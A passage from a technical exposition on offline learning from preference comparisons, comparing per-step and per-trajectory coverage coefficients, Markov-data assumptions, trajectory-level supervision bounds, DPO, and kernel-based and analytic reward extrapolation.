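Let $x_h$ be $+1$ if the trajectory takes action 1 at step $h$ and $-1$ if it takes action 2. Every function of the trajectory is a constant plus a weighted sum of products such as $x_3$, $x_3x_7$ and $x_3x_7x_{12}$. In the data, these products are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. Under the target, they all equal 1. The projection formula for linear classes then gives a $C^2$ of half the number of products in the reward class.

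| Reward class | Products | $C^2$ | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over steps | 20 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Also pairs of steps | 210 | 105 | 110,000 |
| Also triples of steps | 1,350 | 675 | 4.6 million |
| Any function | 1,048,575 | 524,287.5 | 2.7 trillion |

The last column assumes that 1,000 comparisons suffice in the first row and that the number needed grows with $C^2$ times the number of features. A thousand comparisons involve 2,000 trajectories, and the chance that the target's trajectory is among them is about 0.2%. The learner can still determine that trajectory's reward when the reward is a sum, because each of the 20 contributions from action 1 occurs in about half of the recorded trajectories.

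This depends heavily on the steps not interacting. Suppose the true reward also includes the 190 products of two steps, each with a weight of 0.01. A fit that gets the sum over steps exactly right then has an error with a standard deviation of 0.14 on the data, but an error of 1.9 on the target's trajectory, where all 190 products equal 1.

### Per-step and per-trajectory coefficients

Write $d_h(s,a)$ for the probability that the target policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h(s,a)$ for the same probability in the data. The *per-step* and *per-trajectory* coefficients are the largest density ratios for single state-action pairs and for whole trajectories:

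$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{\pi_{\text{tar}}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

The per-step coefficient never exceeds the per-trajectory coefficient, because the probability of a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories through it. In the 20-step example, the per-step coefficient is 2 and the per-trajectory coefficient is $2^{20}$. Zhan and colleagues state in their Proposition 2 that for any $C \ge 1$ and any number of steps $H$, some problem has a per-step coefficient of $C$ and a per-trajectory coefficient of $C^H$. Such a problem arises when the data policy takes the target's action with probability $1/C$, independently at each step. In the construction in their appendix, the data never contain any of the target's trajectories, so the per-trajectory coefficient is infinite while the per-step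 coefficient is at most $C$.

The gap also matters for targets that differ only slightly from the data at each step. If the steps are independent under both distributions, and $\chi^2_h$ is the chi-square divergence at step $h$, then

$$C^2_{\text{sum}} = \frac12\sum_{h=1}^H \chi^2_h, \qquad C^2_{\text{any}} = \frac12\left(\prod_{h=1}^H (1+\chi^2_h) - 1\right),$$

where the left-hand formula is for rewards that are sums over steps and the right-hand one for unrestricted rewards. Suppose the target takes action 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0.04 per step. With 20 steps, the squared coefficients are 0.4 and 0.6, so the assumption about the reward hardly matters. With 200 steps, they are 4 and 1,275.

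### Errors that cancel in the data

Per-step coverage is not enough, even when the reward is a sum over steps. For any per-step coefficient above 1 and any trajectory of at least two steps, Zhan and colleagues (Theorem 2) construct problems with such rewards on which every algorithm's worst expected loss stays above a positive constant, however many comparisons it has.

In a two-step example, half of the recorded trajectories take action 1 and then action 2, and the other half take them in the reverse order. Each action makes up half of the data at each step, so the per-step coefficient is at most 2 for every policy. One possible reward function gives a reward of 1 for each use of action 1, and another does the same for action 2. Under both, every recorded trajectory has a total reward of 1, so labellers choose at random and the comparisons cannot distinguish the two functions.

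The best policy takes action 1 twice under one reward function and action 2 twice under the other, and earns 2 in each case. Any trajectory's totals under the two functions add up to 2, so every policy earns at least 1 less than the best policy under one of them.

The error of the wrong reward function is $+1$ for each action 1 and $-1$ for each action 2. These errors cancel on every recorded trajectory, so the denominator of the coverage coefficient is zero. They add up to 2 on the target's trajectory, so the numerator is 2.

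Strong correlation that falls short of this extreme also weakens coverage. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the data, with both actions still equally common at each step. For the target that takes action 1 twice, the linear formula gives

$$C^2 = \frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

This is 1 when the steps are independent, 10 at $\rho = -0.9$ and 100 at $\rho = -0.99$, while the per-step coefficient is 2 throughout. Positive correlation improves coverage of this target but worsens coverage of one that takes action 1 and then action 2, whose squared coefficient is $1/(1-\rho)$.

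### Data from a Markov policy

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They compare process supervision, which labels every step, with outcome supervision, which labels only the complete trajectory. They prove that when rewards are sums over steps, outcome supervision also needs only per-step coverage, though with additional factors of $H$.

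Their main tool is the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. Let $f$ be a function of a state and an action, such as the error in a step's reward, and let $f(\tau)$ be its sum along a trajectory. If a *Markov* policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone, collected the data, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \;\le\; c\,H^3\, C_{\text{step}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]$$

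for every policy $\pi$, with $C_{\text{step}}$ computed for that policy. The proof obtains the constant $c = 7{,}425$, so the lemma is informative about growth rates and not about actual sample sizes.

The proof has to rule out the cancellation in the two-step example. Suppose $f(\tau)$ is close to zero on nearly all recorded trajectories, and consider a state $s$ that occurs often in the data. Given $s$, the steps after it are independent of the steps before it. If the sum of the later errors varied much between visits, it could not always offset the sum of the earlier errors, and $f(\tau)$ would be far from zero on many trajectories. So at a typical state, the earlier errors add up to nearly the same number $b(s)$ on almost every visit, and the later errors add up to nearly $-b(s)$.

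A step from $s$ to $s'$ therefore has an error close to $b(s') - b(s)$, apart from rare exceptions. Each kind of exception is at most $C_{\text{step}}$ times as frequent under the policy $\pi$ as in the data, because the transition probabilities are the same in both. This means the proof can change from the data to $\pi$ one step at a time, without using the density ratio of a whole trajectory. Along a typical trajectory of $\pi$, the differences $b(s') - b(s)$ telescope, leaving only the values of $b$ at the start and the end, which are both close to zero.

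One factor of $H$ in the lemma comes from allowing for an exception at any of the $H$ steps. The other two come from squaring the sum of small discrepancies over the steps.

The lemma does not imply that the fitted reward of each step is accurate. Moving a fixed amount of reward from step 1 to step 2 leaves the total of every trajectory unchanged. This shift cannot be detected from comparisons, but it does not change which policy is best.

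### A bound on the coverage coefficient

Ren and Xie, in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use a sharper inequality, which they credit to Yuan and colleagues (2025). It has $H$ in place of $H^3$ and bounds the square of the average error instead of the average of the squared error. The coverage coefficient also contains the average error. For a Markov data policy that also supplies the baseline, it satisfies

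$$C^2 \;\le\; \frac12 \sum_{h=1}^H \chi^2(d_h, \mu_h) \;\le\; \frac{H\,(C_{\text{step}} - 1)}{2}.$$

To prove the first inequality, let $e(\tau)$ be the sum of a candidate reward function's step errors. Define $A_h(s,a)$ as the expected error from step $h$ onward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the data policy, minus the expected error when the data policy also chooses the action at step $h$. Because the data policy is Markov, $A_h$ depends only on the current state and action.

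The difference between the target's average error and the data's is the sum of the averages of $A_h$ under the target. This is the performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning. In the data, the total error is the sum of its mean, the terms $A_h$, and terms for the initial state and the random transitions. These terms are all uncorrelated, so the variances of the $A_h$ add up to at most the variance of $e(\tau)$. With the density ratio $w_h = d_h/\mu_h$ at each step, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

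$$\left(\sum_h \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(w_h - 1)A_h\big]\right)^2 \le \sum_h \chi^2(d_h,\mu_h)\; \sum_h \mathbb{E}_\mu[A_h^2] \;\le\; \sum_h \chi^2(d_h,\mu_h)\;\mathrm{Var}_\mu(e).$$

Dividing by $2\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(e)$ proves the bound. The 20-step example attains it, since 20 divergences of 1 give $C^2 = 10$.

We can use this bound directly in FREEHAND's guarantee. If the reward is a sum over steps, the environment is known and the data policy is Markov, then per-step coverage of the target policy alone is sufficient, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $H\,C_{\text{step}}$, apart from the effects of reward range and class size.

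### The assumption that separates the two results

Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution of trajectories in the data, while Jia and colleagues require the trajectories to come from a Markov policy. The two-step example has only one state at step 2, so a Markov policy would choose its second action independently of its first. In the data, however, the second action is always the opposite of the first. The sum of earlier errors is therefore sometimes $+1$ and sometimes $-1$ at the same state, and the later error always cancels it.

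The other assumptions do not explain the difference. Both results apply to rewards that are sums over steps, and requiring coverage of every policy would not help, because the per-step coefficient in the two-step example is at most 2 for every policy.

Including the earlier actions in the state always restores the Markov property. In the example, the state at step 2 would then record the first action. The data would contain no case of action 1 in the state that follows action 1, so coverage would still fail, but the failure would now show in the target's per-step coefficient, which would be infinite.

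Pooling data from several sources can break the assumption even if each source satisfies it. The two-step dataset is an equal mixture of trajectories from two Markov policies, one that takes action 1 and then action 2, and one that does the reverse. A dataset that combines trajectories from several robot controllers, or from several stages of one controller's training, can have the same problem. The bound still applies to any single source that covers the target by itself. If that source supplies a share $q$ of the trajectories and serves as the baseline, the variance of any error over the whole dataset is at least $q$ times its variance over that share, so the bound on $C^2$ grows by a factor of at most $1/q$.

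### Covering the parts without their combinations

Data that are not Markov can still cover a target well if the correlations between steps are moderate. Let $\lambda$ be the largest number for which every candidate error satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}_\mu\Big(\sum_h e_h\Big) \;\ge\; \lambda \sum_h \mathrm{Var}_\mu(e_h).$$

The same use of Cauchy-Schwarz then gives $C^2 \le \frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_h \chi^2(d_h,\mu_h)$. This requires coverage only of the *marginals*, the distributions of the state-action pair at each step, taken separately from the other steps. Here $\lambda = 1$ if the steps are independent, and $\lambda = 1 - |\rho|$ for the two-step data. The change from covered marginals to a new joint distribution is also a problem in out-of-domain generalization, for which Jia and colleagues cite Dong and Ma (2022).

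A small $\lambda$ can be harmless. If the first action determines the next state, a candidate function can have an error on that action and the opposite error on the next state. These errors cancel exactly, so $\lambda$ is zero, but they also cancel under every other policy. The earlier bound still holds in this case for Markov data.

A target policy can therefore have a modest coefficient even if its trajectory is absent from the data. Suppose a third of the recorded two-step trajectories take action 2 twice, a third take action 1 only at the first step, and a third take it only at the second step. The target policy takes action 1 at both steps. If the reward is a sum of per-step rewards, $C^2$ is 4, although the density ratio is infinite. If the reward may also include an interaction between the two steps, the coefficient is infinite too, because no recorded trajectory takes action 1 at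 both steps.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) studies the same pattern in ordinary regression, such as when scientists test drugs one at a time and want to predict the effects of combinations. They call the additive case straightforward. To recover interactions, they assume that random noise enters inside the interaction functions and that the outcome always moves in one direction as the noise increases. They can then use the spread of outcomes for single drugs to infer how the interaction functions behave at values that single drugs alone would not reach. Their method does not apply directly to preferences because it needs the full distribution of a numerical outcome, and a comparison provides only one binary label.

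### From trajectory comparisons to a policy

In their Theorem 4, Jia and colleagues apply the lemma to comparisons. They join the two trajectories of a pair end to end into one trajectory of $2H$ steps, and count errors positively in the first half and negatively in the second. The sum of these signed errors is the error in the difference between the two trajectories' rewards. The per-step coefficient of the joined process is the larger of the two policies' coefficients.

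Let $\hat r$ be the maximum-likelihood reward function from a class of $K$ functions whose trajectory totals lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$. If a Markov policy generated both trajectories in each of $n$ pairs, then for any policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ the average absolute error in their reward difference is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\, V_{\max}\, e^{2V_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{\max\{C_{\text{step}}(\pi),\, C_{\text{step}}(\pi')\}\,\log(K/\delta)}{n}}.$$

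If the learner simply maximizes $\hat r$, one of the two policies is the learned policy, so a guarantee before training requires all-policy coverage.

Jia and colleagues remove this requirement for datasets that record the total reward of each trajectory. Their algorithm is pessimistic about both the environment and the reward, and its loss depends only on the per-step coefficient of the optimal policy. When the data are preferences and the environment is known, FREEHAND achieves the same through the bound on $C$ above.

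The theory also supports a simple method that reuses existing algorithms. The method fits step rewards to the recorded totals on half of the data, labels the other half with the fitted rewards, and runs an ordinary offline algorithm on that labeled half. It again requires coverage of all policies, because it fixes the reward function before choosing a policy.

### The price of one label per trajectory

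Ren and Xie, in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine how the loss grows with the length of the trajectory. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and each trajectory has one label between 0 and $H$ whose expected value is the total reward. Their algorithm, OPAC, repeatedly finds a reward function and a value function that fit the data but are unfavourable to the current policy. It then shifts the policy towards actions that this value function rates highly. The loss is of order

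$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)}{n}},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the class. Equivalently, about $H^4 C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)/\epsilon^2$ trajectories suffice for a loss of $\epsilon$. Rescaling the pessimistic result of Jia and colleagues to the same range of rewards gives $H^5$ instead of $H^4$.

OPAC needs a realizable reward class and a class of value functions that can represent the value of each policy. The value function class must also be able to represent the sum of any candidate step reward and the expected value of the next state, a condition called Bellman completeness. Enlarging the value function class can break this condition, because the larger class has more such sums to represent.

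Ren and Xie also prove a lower bound of order $H^2/\sqrt n$, even when the environment is deterministic and $C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)$ is at most 2. The bound is this large because the labels are noisy. Suppose each label is either 0 or $H$, with a chance of $H$ that depends on the total reward. The label's standard deviation is about $H/2$, so a learner can estimate the effect of one action only to within about $H/\sqrt n$. If the true effects are of that size, the learner chooses wrongly at a constant fraction of the $H$ steps and loses about $H^2/\sqrt n$ in total. If the labels were the exact total rewards, about $H$ suitably varied trajectories would reveal all the effects in this example.

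Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order $H^3/\epsilon^2$ for learners who observe every step's reward, and attribute the additional factor of $H$ to compressing the step rewards into a single label. Their upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithmic factors, which include the logarithms of the function class sizes. If each step has its own unknown reward parameters, the logarithm of the reward class size grows in proportion to $H$.

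With preferences in place of scalar labels, OPAC's guarantee keeps the leading term $H^2\sqrt{C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)/n}$ and gains factors that depend on the preference model. Ren and Xie treat these factors as fixed, but define them over total rewards that range from 0 to $H$. The flatness of the sigmoid over that range grows exponentially with $H$, as with $\kappa$ in FREEHAND's guarantee. The loss therefore grows polynomially with $H$ only if labellers become less sensitive to a given reward difference as trajectories lengthen. The lower bound applies only to scalar labels.

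### Outcomes that are not sums

Some outcomes combine the steps differently. A proof, for example, fails if any step is wrong. Ren and Xie model this kind of outcome as a product of step rewards that are each 0 or 1. They prove that any offline learner may need at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories to bring its expected loss below 1/8, even if the environment is deterministic and the per-step coefficient is at most 2. For $H = 20$ steps, this is 262,144 trajectories.

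The 20-step example shows the difficulty if we change its reward so that a trajectory succeeds only when all 20 actions match an unknown code. Random data contain the code about once in a million trajectories, and every other trajectory is labeled a failure, which rules out one code. The reward class is small by the usual measure, the logarithm of its size, which is about 14 for $2^{20}$ functions. But the reward for a wrong code differs from the true reward on only two trajectories, both extremely rare in the data. The squared coverage coefficient for the policy that follows the true code is 262,144.

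To mark out outcomes that a learner can handle, Ren and Xie define two coefficients for a known rule $\sigma$ that combines the step rewards into an outcome $R(\tau; r)$. The reward process coefficient measures how much information about the step rewards is lost in the outcome:

$$\kappa_\mu(\sigma) = \sup_{r \ne r'} \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(\tau;r) - R(\tau;r'))^2\big]}.$$

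In the code example, this ratio is about 10.5 million for two codes that differ at every step. Their step rewards differ everywhere, but their outcomes are almost always the same.

The Bellman inverse coefficient $\chi_\mu(\sigma)$ has the same numerator. The algorithm fits its value function to one-step targets, and the denominator is the squared difference in these targets, summed over the steps. For sums, the coefficient is 1 because a change in a step's reward changes the target by the same amount. For products, the target changes by that amount times the estimated chance of success in the remaining steps. If that chance is 1%, a reward difference shrinks by a factor of 100 and the coefficient is at least 10,000.

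For suitable rules, the main terms in the loss of a generalized OPAC are of order

$$V_{\max}^2 L\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_\mu(\sigma)\,H^2\,C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\chi_\mu(\sigma)\,H^4}{n}}\right),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible outcome and $L$ limits how quickly the rule responds to a step's reward. The rule must also be a linear function, possibly with a constant, of the value of the remaining steps. This lets the algorithm replace that value by its average. Products satisfy this condition, so their difficulty appears in the two coefficients.

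The reward process coefficient can be larger than necessary because it depends on the individual step rewards. With an ordinary sum, moving a constant from one step's reward to another's leaves every outcome unchanged, so $\kappa_\mu$ is infinite unless the reward class excludes such changes. The guarantee for ordinary sums avoids this problem by controlling only the totals. Ren and Xie acknowledge that their conditions do not identify all learnable outcomes.

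### Tokens, states and language models

Per-step coverage helps most when many different trajectories pass through the same states, as they can in robotics. Jia and colleagues apply their lemma there to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over steps, because the log-probability of a trajectory's actions is a sum of the log-probabilities of each action. In their Theorem 5, the loss in KL-penalized reward is of order

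$$H^{3/2}\,V_{\max}\,e^{2V_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C_{\text{step}}(\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The theorem requires a deterministic environment and a class $\Pi$ of Markov policies that contains the optimal policy for the penalized objective. Its guarantee depends on the coverage of every policy in $\Pi$ because DPO is not pessimistic.

The theorem also assumes that, for every policy in the class, the logarithm of the density ratio of any trajectory is at most $V_{\max}/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. This limits how much the theorem can improve on per-trajectory bounds. With $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the per-trajectory coefficient that the theorem replaces with the per-step one can be as large as about 22,000. The theorem does not apply when the density ratio is unbounded.

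The lemma doesn't help with language models if each token counts as a step. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, so the model that generates the data is automatically a Markov policy. But the last token and the state before it together contain the entire answer, so the per-step coefficient is essentially the per-trajectory coefficient, as Jia and colleagues point out. If the target policy makes each of 100 tokens in an answer 10% more probable than the data policy does, the density ratio at the last step is about 13,800.

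Assuming a sum over steps also places no restriction on the reward in this setting. The term for the last token can depend on everything before it, so the sum can represent any function of the answer. If the states in the 20-step example recorded all earlier actions, the class of sums would become unrestricted, and $C^2$ would rise from 10 to 524,287.5.

A designer could shrink the reward class considerably by using larger steps and a more restrictive reward, such as a sum of scores that each depend on a single sentence. But a language model writes each sentence based on the earlier ones, so the data may not be Markov once the state omits those sentences, and errors in different sentences' scores could cancel. If the scores are linear in known features with shared weights, the designer can check for this cancellation before collecting labels. They sum each feature over the sentences of an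 answer and apply the linear coverage formula to the totals, using variation between answers to the same prompt.

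## Smooth rewards and kernel classes

In the reward classes covered so far, comparisons give information about responses outside the data only when the reward depends on a limited set of features or steps. A designer may be unable to list such features but willing to assume that similar responses have similar rewards. This smoothness assumption allows infinitely many features but limits how strongly the reward can depend on most of them. The coverage coefficient is then often infinite, but the error on the target policy can still go to zero as the error on the data goes to zero.

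### Kernel classes

A *kernel* $k(y,y')$ is a measure of similarity between two responses. For responses described by vectors, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert y-y'\rVert^2/2s^2)$. Weighted sums of the functions $k(\cdot,y')$, together with their limits, form a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. Under mild conditions the kernel also has an expansion into features,

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \rho_j\,\psi_j(y)\,\psi_j(y'),$$

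where the functions $\psi_j$ have variance one over the data and are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues $\rho_j$ fall towards zero. Since comparisons cannot detect constants, suppose that the kernel has been centred so that every $\psi_j$ also has mean zero over the data.

An error in the reward is then $e = \sum_j a_j\psi_j$, with variance $\sum_j a_j^2$ over the data and squared norm $\sum_j a_j^2/\rho_j$. The kernel class contains all rewards with norm at most $B/2$, so any two of them differ by a function with norm at most $B$. Functions $\psi_j$ with a high index usually oscillate quickly. Because their eigenvalues are small, even a small coefficient on one of them adds a lot to the norm, so bounding the norm enforces smoothness.

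### The regularized coefficient

Let $\Delta$ and $\Sigma$ again be the target's mean feature difference and the data's feature covariance, now for the features $\sqrt{\rho_j}\,\psi_j$, and let $b_j$ be the average of $\psi_j$ under the target policy. The *regularized coefficient* is

$$C_\lambda^2 = \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta = \tfrac12\sum_{j}\frac{\rho_j}{\rho_j+\lambda}\,b_j^2 .$$

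At $\lambda = 0$ it equals the ordinary $C^2$. For positive $\lambda$, features with eigenvalues well above $\lambda$ count almost fully, and those with eigenvalues well below $\lambda$ hardly count.

With a large $\lambda$, the coefficient therefore requires little more than feature-direction coverage along the few leading features. As $\lambda$ shrinks, more features enter the sum. Chen, Mustafi and colleagues (2024), in *(De)-regularized Maximum Mean Discrepancy Gradient Flow*, study the same quantity, apart from centring and constant factors, as a distance between distributions. They prove that it tends to the chi-square divergence as $\lambda$ goes to zero, provided that the density ratio has a finite second moment and the kernel is *universal*, meaning that its functions can approximate any other function. With a universal kernel, such as the Gaussian, the coefficient therefore comes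 to require response-space coverage as $\lambda$ shrinks.

The *effective dimension* counts the features that remain active at a given $\lambda$:

$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\rho_j}{\rho_j+\lambda}.$$

It takes over the role that the number of features plays for a linear class. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, analyse kernel ridge regression, which fits observed values with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared norm. If the density ratio never exceeds $D$, their bound on the mean squared error under the target is of order

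$$\lambda D\,\lVert r^*\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 D\,\frac{\log n}{n}\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda D},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise level and $\mu_j$ are the kernel's eigenvalues under the target distribution. The first term is the bias from the penalty. The second is the noise, and its sum is an effective dimension. The best $\lambda$ becomes smaller as $D$ grows, so poorer coverage calls for a weaker penalty.

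### An infinite coefficient and a vanishing error

Write $\varepsilon$ for the standard deviation of the error $e$ over the data. The *modulus of continuity* is the largest error on the target policy that is compatible with a given error on the data:

$$\omega(\varepsilon) = \sup\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e] \;:\; \mathrm{sd}_\mu(e)\le\varepsilon\,\big\},$$

where $e$ ranges over differences between two reward functions in the class. The coverage coefficient describes $\omega$ by a straight line through the origin, and it is infinite when no such line is steep enough.

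For a kernel class, the regularized coefficient determines the modulus almost exactly. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the target error is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+\lambda B^2}\cdot\sqrt2\,C_\lambda$ for any $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = \varepsilon^2/B^2$ gives the upper bound in

$$\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\,C_\lambda \;\le\; \omega(\varepsilon)\;\le\; 2\,\varepsilon\,C_\lambda .$$

If an error's variance divided by $\varepsilon^2$ and its squared norm divided by $B^2$ add up to at most 1, the error satisfies both limits. The lower bound comes from considering only these errors.

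In the line example, the error on target B is bounded even though $C$ is infinite. The data are uniform between 0 and 1, and target B always produces $t = 1.5$. Take the rescaled Legendre polynomials as the $\psi_j$, with eigenvalues $\rho_j = 100^{-j}$ and norm bound $B = 1$. For target B, $b_j^2$ grows about 13.9-fold with each degree, so the sum for $C^2$ diverges. But the eigenvalues fall 100-fold with each degree, so the norm bound alone limits the error on target B to 0.37. More accurate data reduce it further.

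| Data error $\varepsilon$ | Effective dimension | $C_\lambda^2$ | Largest error on target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 55 | between 0.11 and 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 745 | between 0.039 and 0.055 |
| 0.0001 | 3.5 | 10,200 | between 0.014 and 0.020 |

Each tenfold reduction in the error $\varepsilon$ on the data activates one more feature and raises $C_\lambda^2$ about fourteenfold, but the product $\varepsilon C_\lambda$ still shrinks by a factor of about 2.7.

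More generally, $\lambda C_\lambda^2$ tends to half the squared length of the part of $\Delta$ that lies in directions where the data have no variance. If $\Delta$ has no such part, the error on the target goes to zero, though possibly slowly. Grabovsky and Hovsepyan (2019), in *Explicit power laws in analytic continuation problems via reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, establish the same pattern for extending an analytic function beyond a curve where it has been measured. The unregularized sum diverges in all but some easy cases, but the worst error at a point off the curve still goes to zero. They show that this error is a fractional power of the data error when the eigenvalues and the features at that point both decay exponentially. Their formula gives an exponent of 0.43 for the table above.

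### Four possible outcomes

There are four cases for how $\omega(\varepsilon)$ behaves as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and target B can fall into any of them, depending on the reward class.

| Error on the target | Behaviour of $\omega(\varepsilon)$ | A class with this outcome for target B |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the data error | $\omega(\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ stays bounded | linear rewards, $\omega(\varepsilon)\approx 3.5\,\varepsilon$ |
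| Vanishes more slowly | $\omega(\varepsilon)\to0$ but $\omega(\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\to\infty$ | analytic rewards |
| Bounded, does not vanish | $\omega(\varepsilon)$ has a positive limit | $L$-Lipschitz rewards |
| No bound | $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is infinite | all functions |

If all rewards must lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the last case formally becomes the third, but the remaining uncertainty can still span the whole range.

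The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels can lead to different errors on target B from the same data. Every function in the Gaussian kernel's space is analytic, so one that is constant between 0 and 1 is constant everywhere, and the error on target B vanishes. The space of the Laplacian kernel, $\exp(-|t-t'|/s)$, contains functions with kinks, including some that are zero up to $t = 1$ and rise afterwards, so some error on target B always remains. Both kernels are universal, so with either one the error is proportional to the data error only if the target's density ratio has a finite second moment.

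The modulus fits directly into the proof that Zhan and colleagues give for FREEHAND, their pessimistic algorithm. Using $\omega$ instead of $C$ in its last step gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\omega(\varepsilon_n),\qquad \varepsilon_n^2 = \frac{c\,\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n},$$

which remains informative when $C$ is infinite.

### Analytic rewards

A function is analytic if a convergent power series represents it near every point. Its values on an interval then determine it elsewhere, although small errors grow with distance. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, calculate how fast. They rescale the data to the interval from $-1$ to 1 and assume that the function is analytic, with absolute value at most $Q$, inside an ellipse in the complex plane. The ellipse has its foci at $\pm1$, and its two semi-axes add up to $\rho$. If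 the data error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere on the interval, the error at a point $x > 1$ inside the ellipse is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$Q\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{Q}\right)^{\alpha(x)},\qquad \alpha(x) = 1-\frac{\log\big(x+\sqrt{x^2-1}\big)}{\log\rho}.$$

The exponent falls from 1 at the edge of the data to 0 at the edge of the ellipse. Beyond the ellipse, the error has no bound, since the function could have a pole there. Demanet and Townsend also construct a function that stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero on the data and departs from zero at this rate outside the data, so no other method can do substantially better.

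Target B is at $x = 2$ in these coordinates. If the data error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the exponent determines how many more comparisons the learner needs to halve the error on target B.

| $\rho$ | Ellipse reaches | Exponent for target B | Comparisons needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $t = 1.8$ | 0.18 | 2,000 times as many |
| 10 | $t = 3.0$ | 0.43 | 25 times as many |
| 100 | $t = 25.5$ | 0.71 | 7 times as many |

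With a linear reward, the factor is 4. The large difference between the rows depends on an assumption that the designer has to make about the reward far outside the data.

An ordinary least-squares polynomial achieves this rate, with a degree that grows as the data become more accurate. With enough samples, the degree is about $\log(Q/\varepsilon)/\log\rho$. For $\rho = 10$, the degree is 2 when $\varepsilon/Q = 0.01$ and 4 when $\varepsilon/Q = 0.0001$. A higher degree would reduce the approximation error but increase the error from noise by more.

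*Entire* functions are analytic in the whole complex plane, so no ellipse limits how far they can be extrapolated. *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (2018) shows that such functions, if their growth is restricted, can be extrapolated arbitrarily far when the data error is small enough.

### Lipschitz rewards

An $L$-Lipschitz reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Even perfect knowledge of such a reward between 0 and 1 leaves its value at $t = 1.5$ anywhere between $r(1)-L/2$ and $r(1)+L/2$, unless values elsewhere on the interval narrow this range. Two candidates can therefore agree on all the data and differ by up to $L$ on target B. With imperfect data,

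$$\omega(\varepsilon)\;\le\; L+(6L\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}.$$

The second term bounds the error at the edge of the data. An error of size $h$ there can shrink by at most $2L$ per unit of distance, so it contributes at least $h^3/(6L)$ to the mean squared error. For $L = 1$, the bound is 1.08 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1.02 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and it never falls below 1.

A pessimistic learner with this class gains nothing by choosing a response outside the data, because the lowest plausible reward of an unseen response is at most the reward of some recorded response minus $L$ times the distance to it. The class does help with responses near or between recorded ones. A target that always produces $t = 0.5$ has an infinite density ratio, because a uniform distribution gives any single point probability zero, but its error still shrinks to zero in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

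Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take the limits on the slope from the data instead of fixing $L$ in advance. They assume that the function's derivatives of some order $q$ are no more extreme outside the data than within them, and use Taylor's theorem to derive the tightest upper and lower bounds that this assumption permits at any point.

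The choice of $q$ affects whether the bounds hold. Suppose the true reward is $t - t^2/4$. Its slope falls from 1 to 0.5 over the data, and its value at $t = 1$ is 0.75. With $q = 1$, the reward at $t = 1.5$ should lie between 1 and 1.25, but the true value is about 0.94 because the slope keeps falling beyond the data, which violates the assumption. With $q = 2$, the two bounds coincide at the true value because the second derivative is constant. Either assumption would lead a pessimistic learner to choose target B over every recorded response, whereas a Lipschitz bound would not.

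*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) uses the term *extrapolation uncertainty* for how much models that agree on the data can disagree outside it, which corresponds to the value of $\omega$ at zero. The paper shows that noise can reduce this uncertainty if it is added to the input before the function is applied, because the outcomes then reflect the function's values at slightly shifted inputs. The Bradley-Terry model adds noise after the reward function is applied, so its labels give no such information about rewards beyond the data.

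### Nearby data in place of overlapping data

Density ratios ignore distance, so they are a poor guide to coverage for smooth rewards. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, replace the probability of the target's exact response with the probability of a ball around it:

$$\rho_h(\mu,\pi_{\text{tar}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{tar}}}\left[\frac{1}{\mu(\text{ball of radius } h \text{ around } y)}\right].$$

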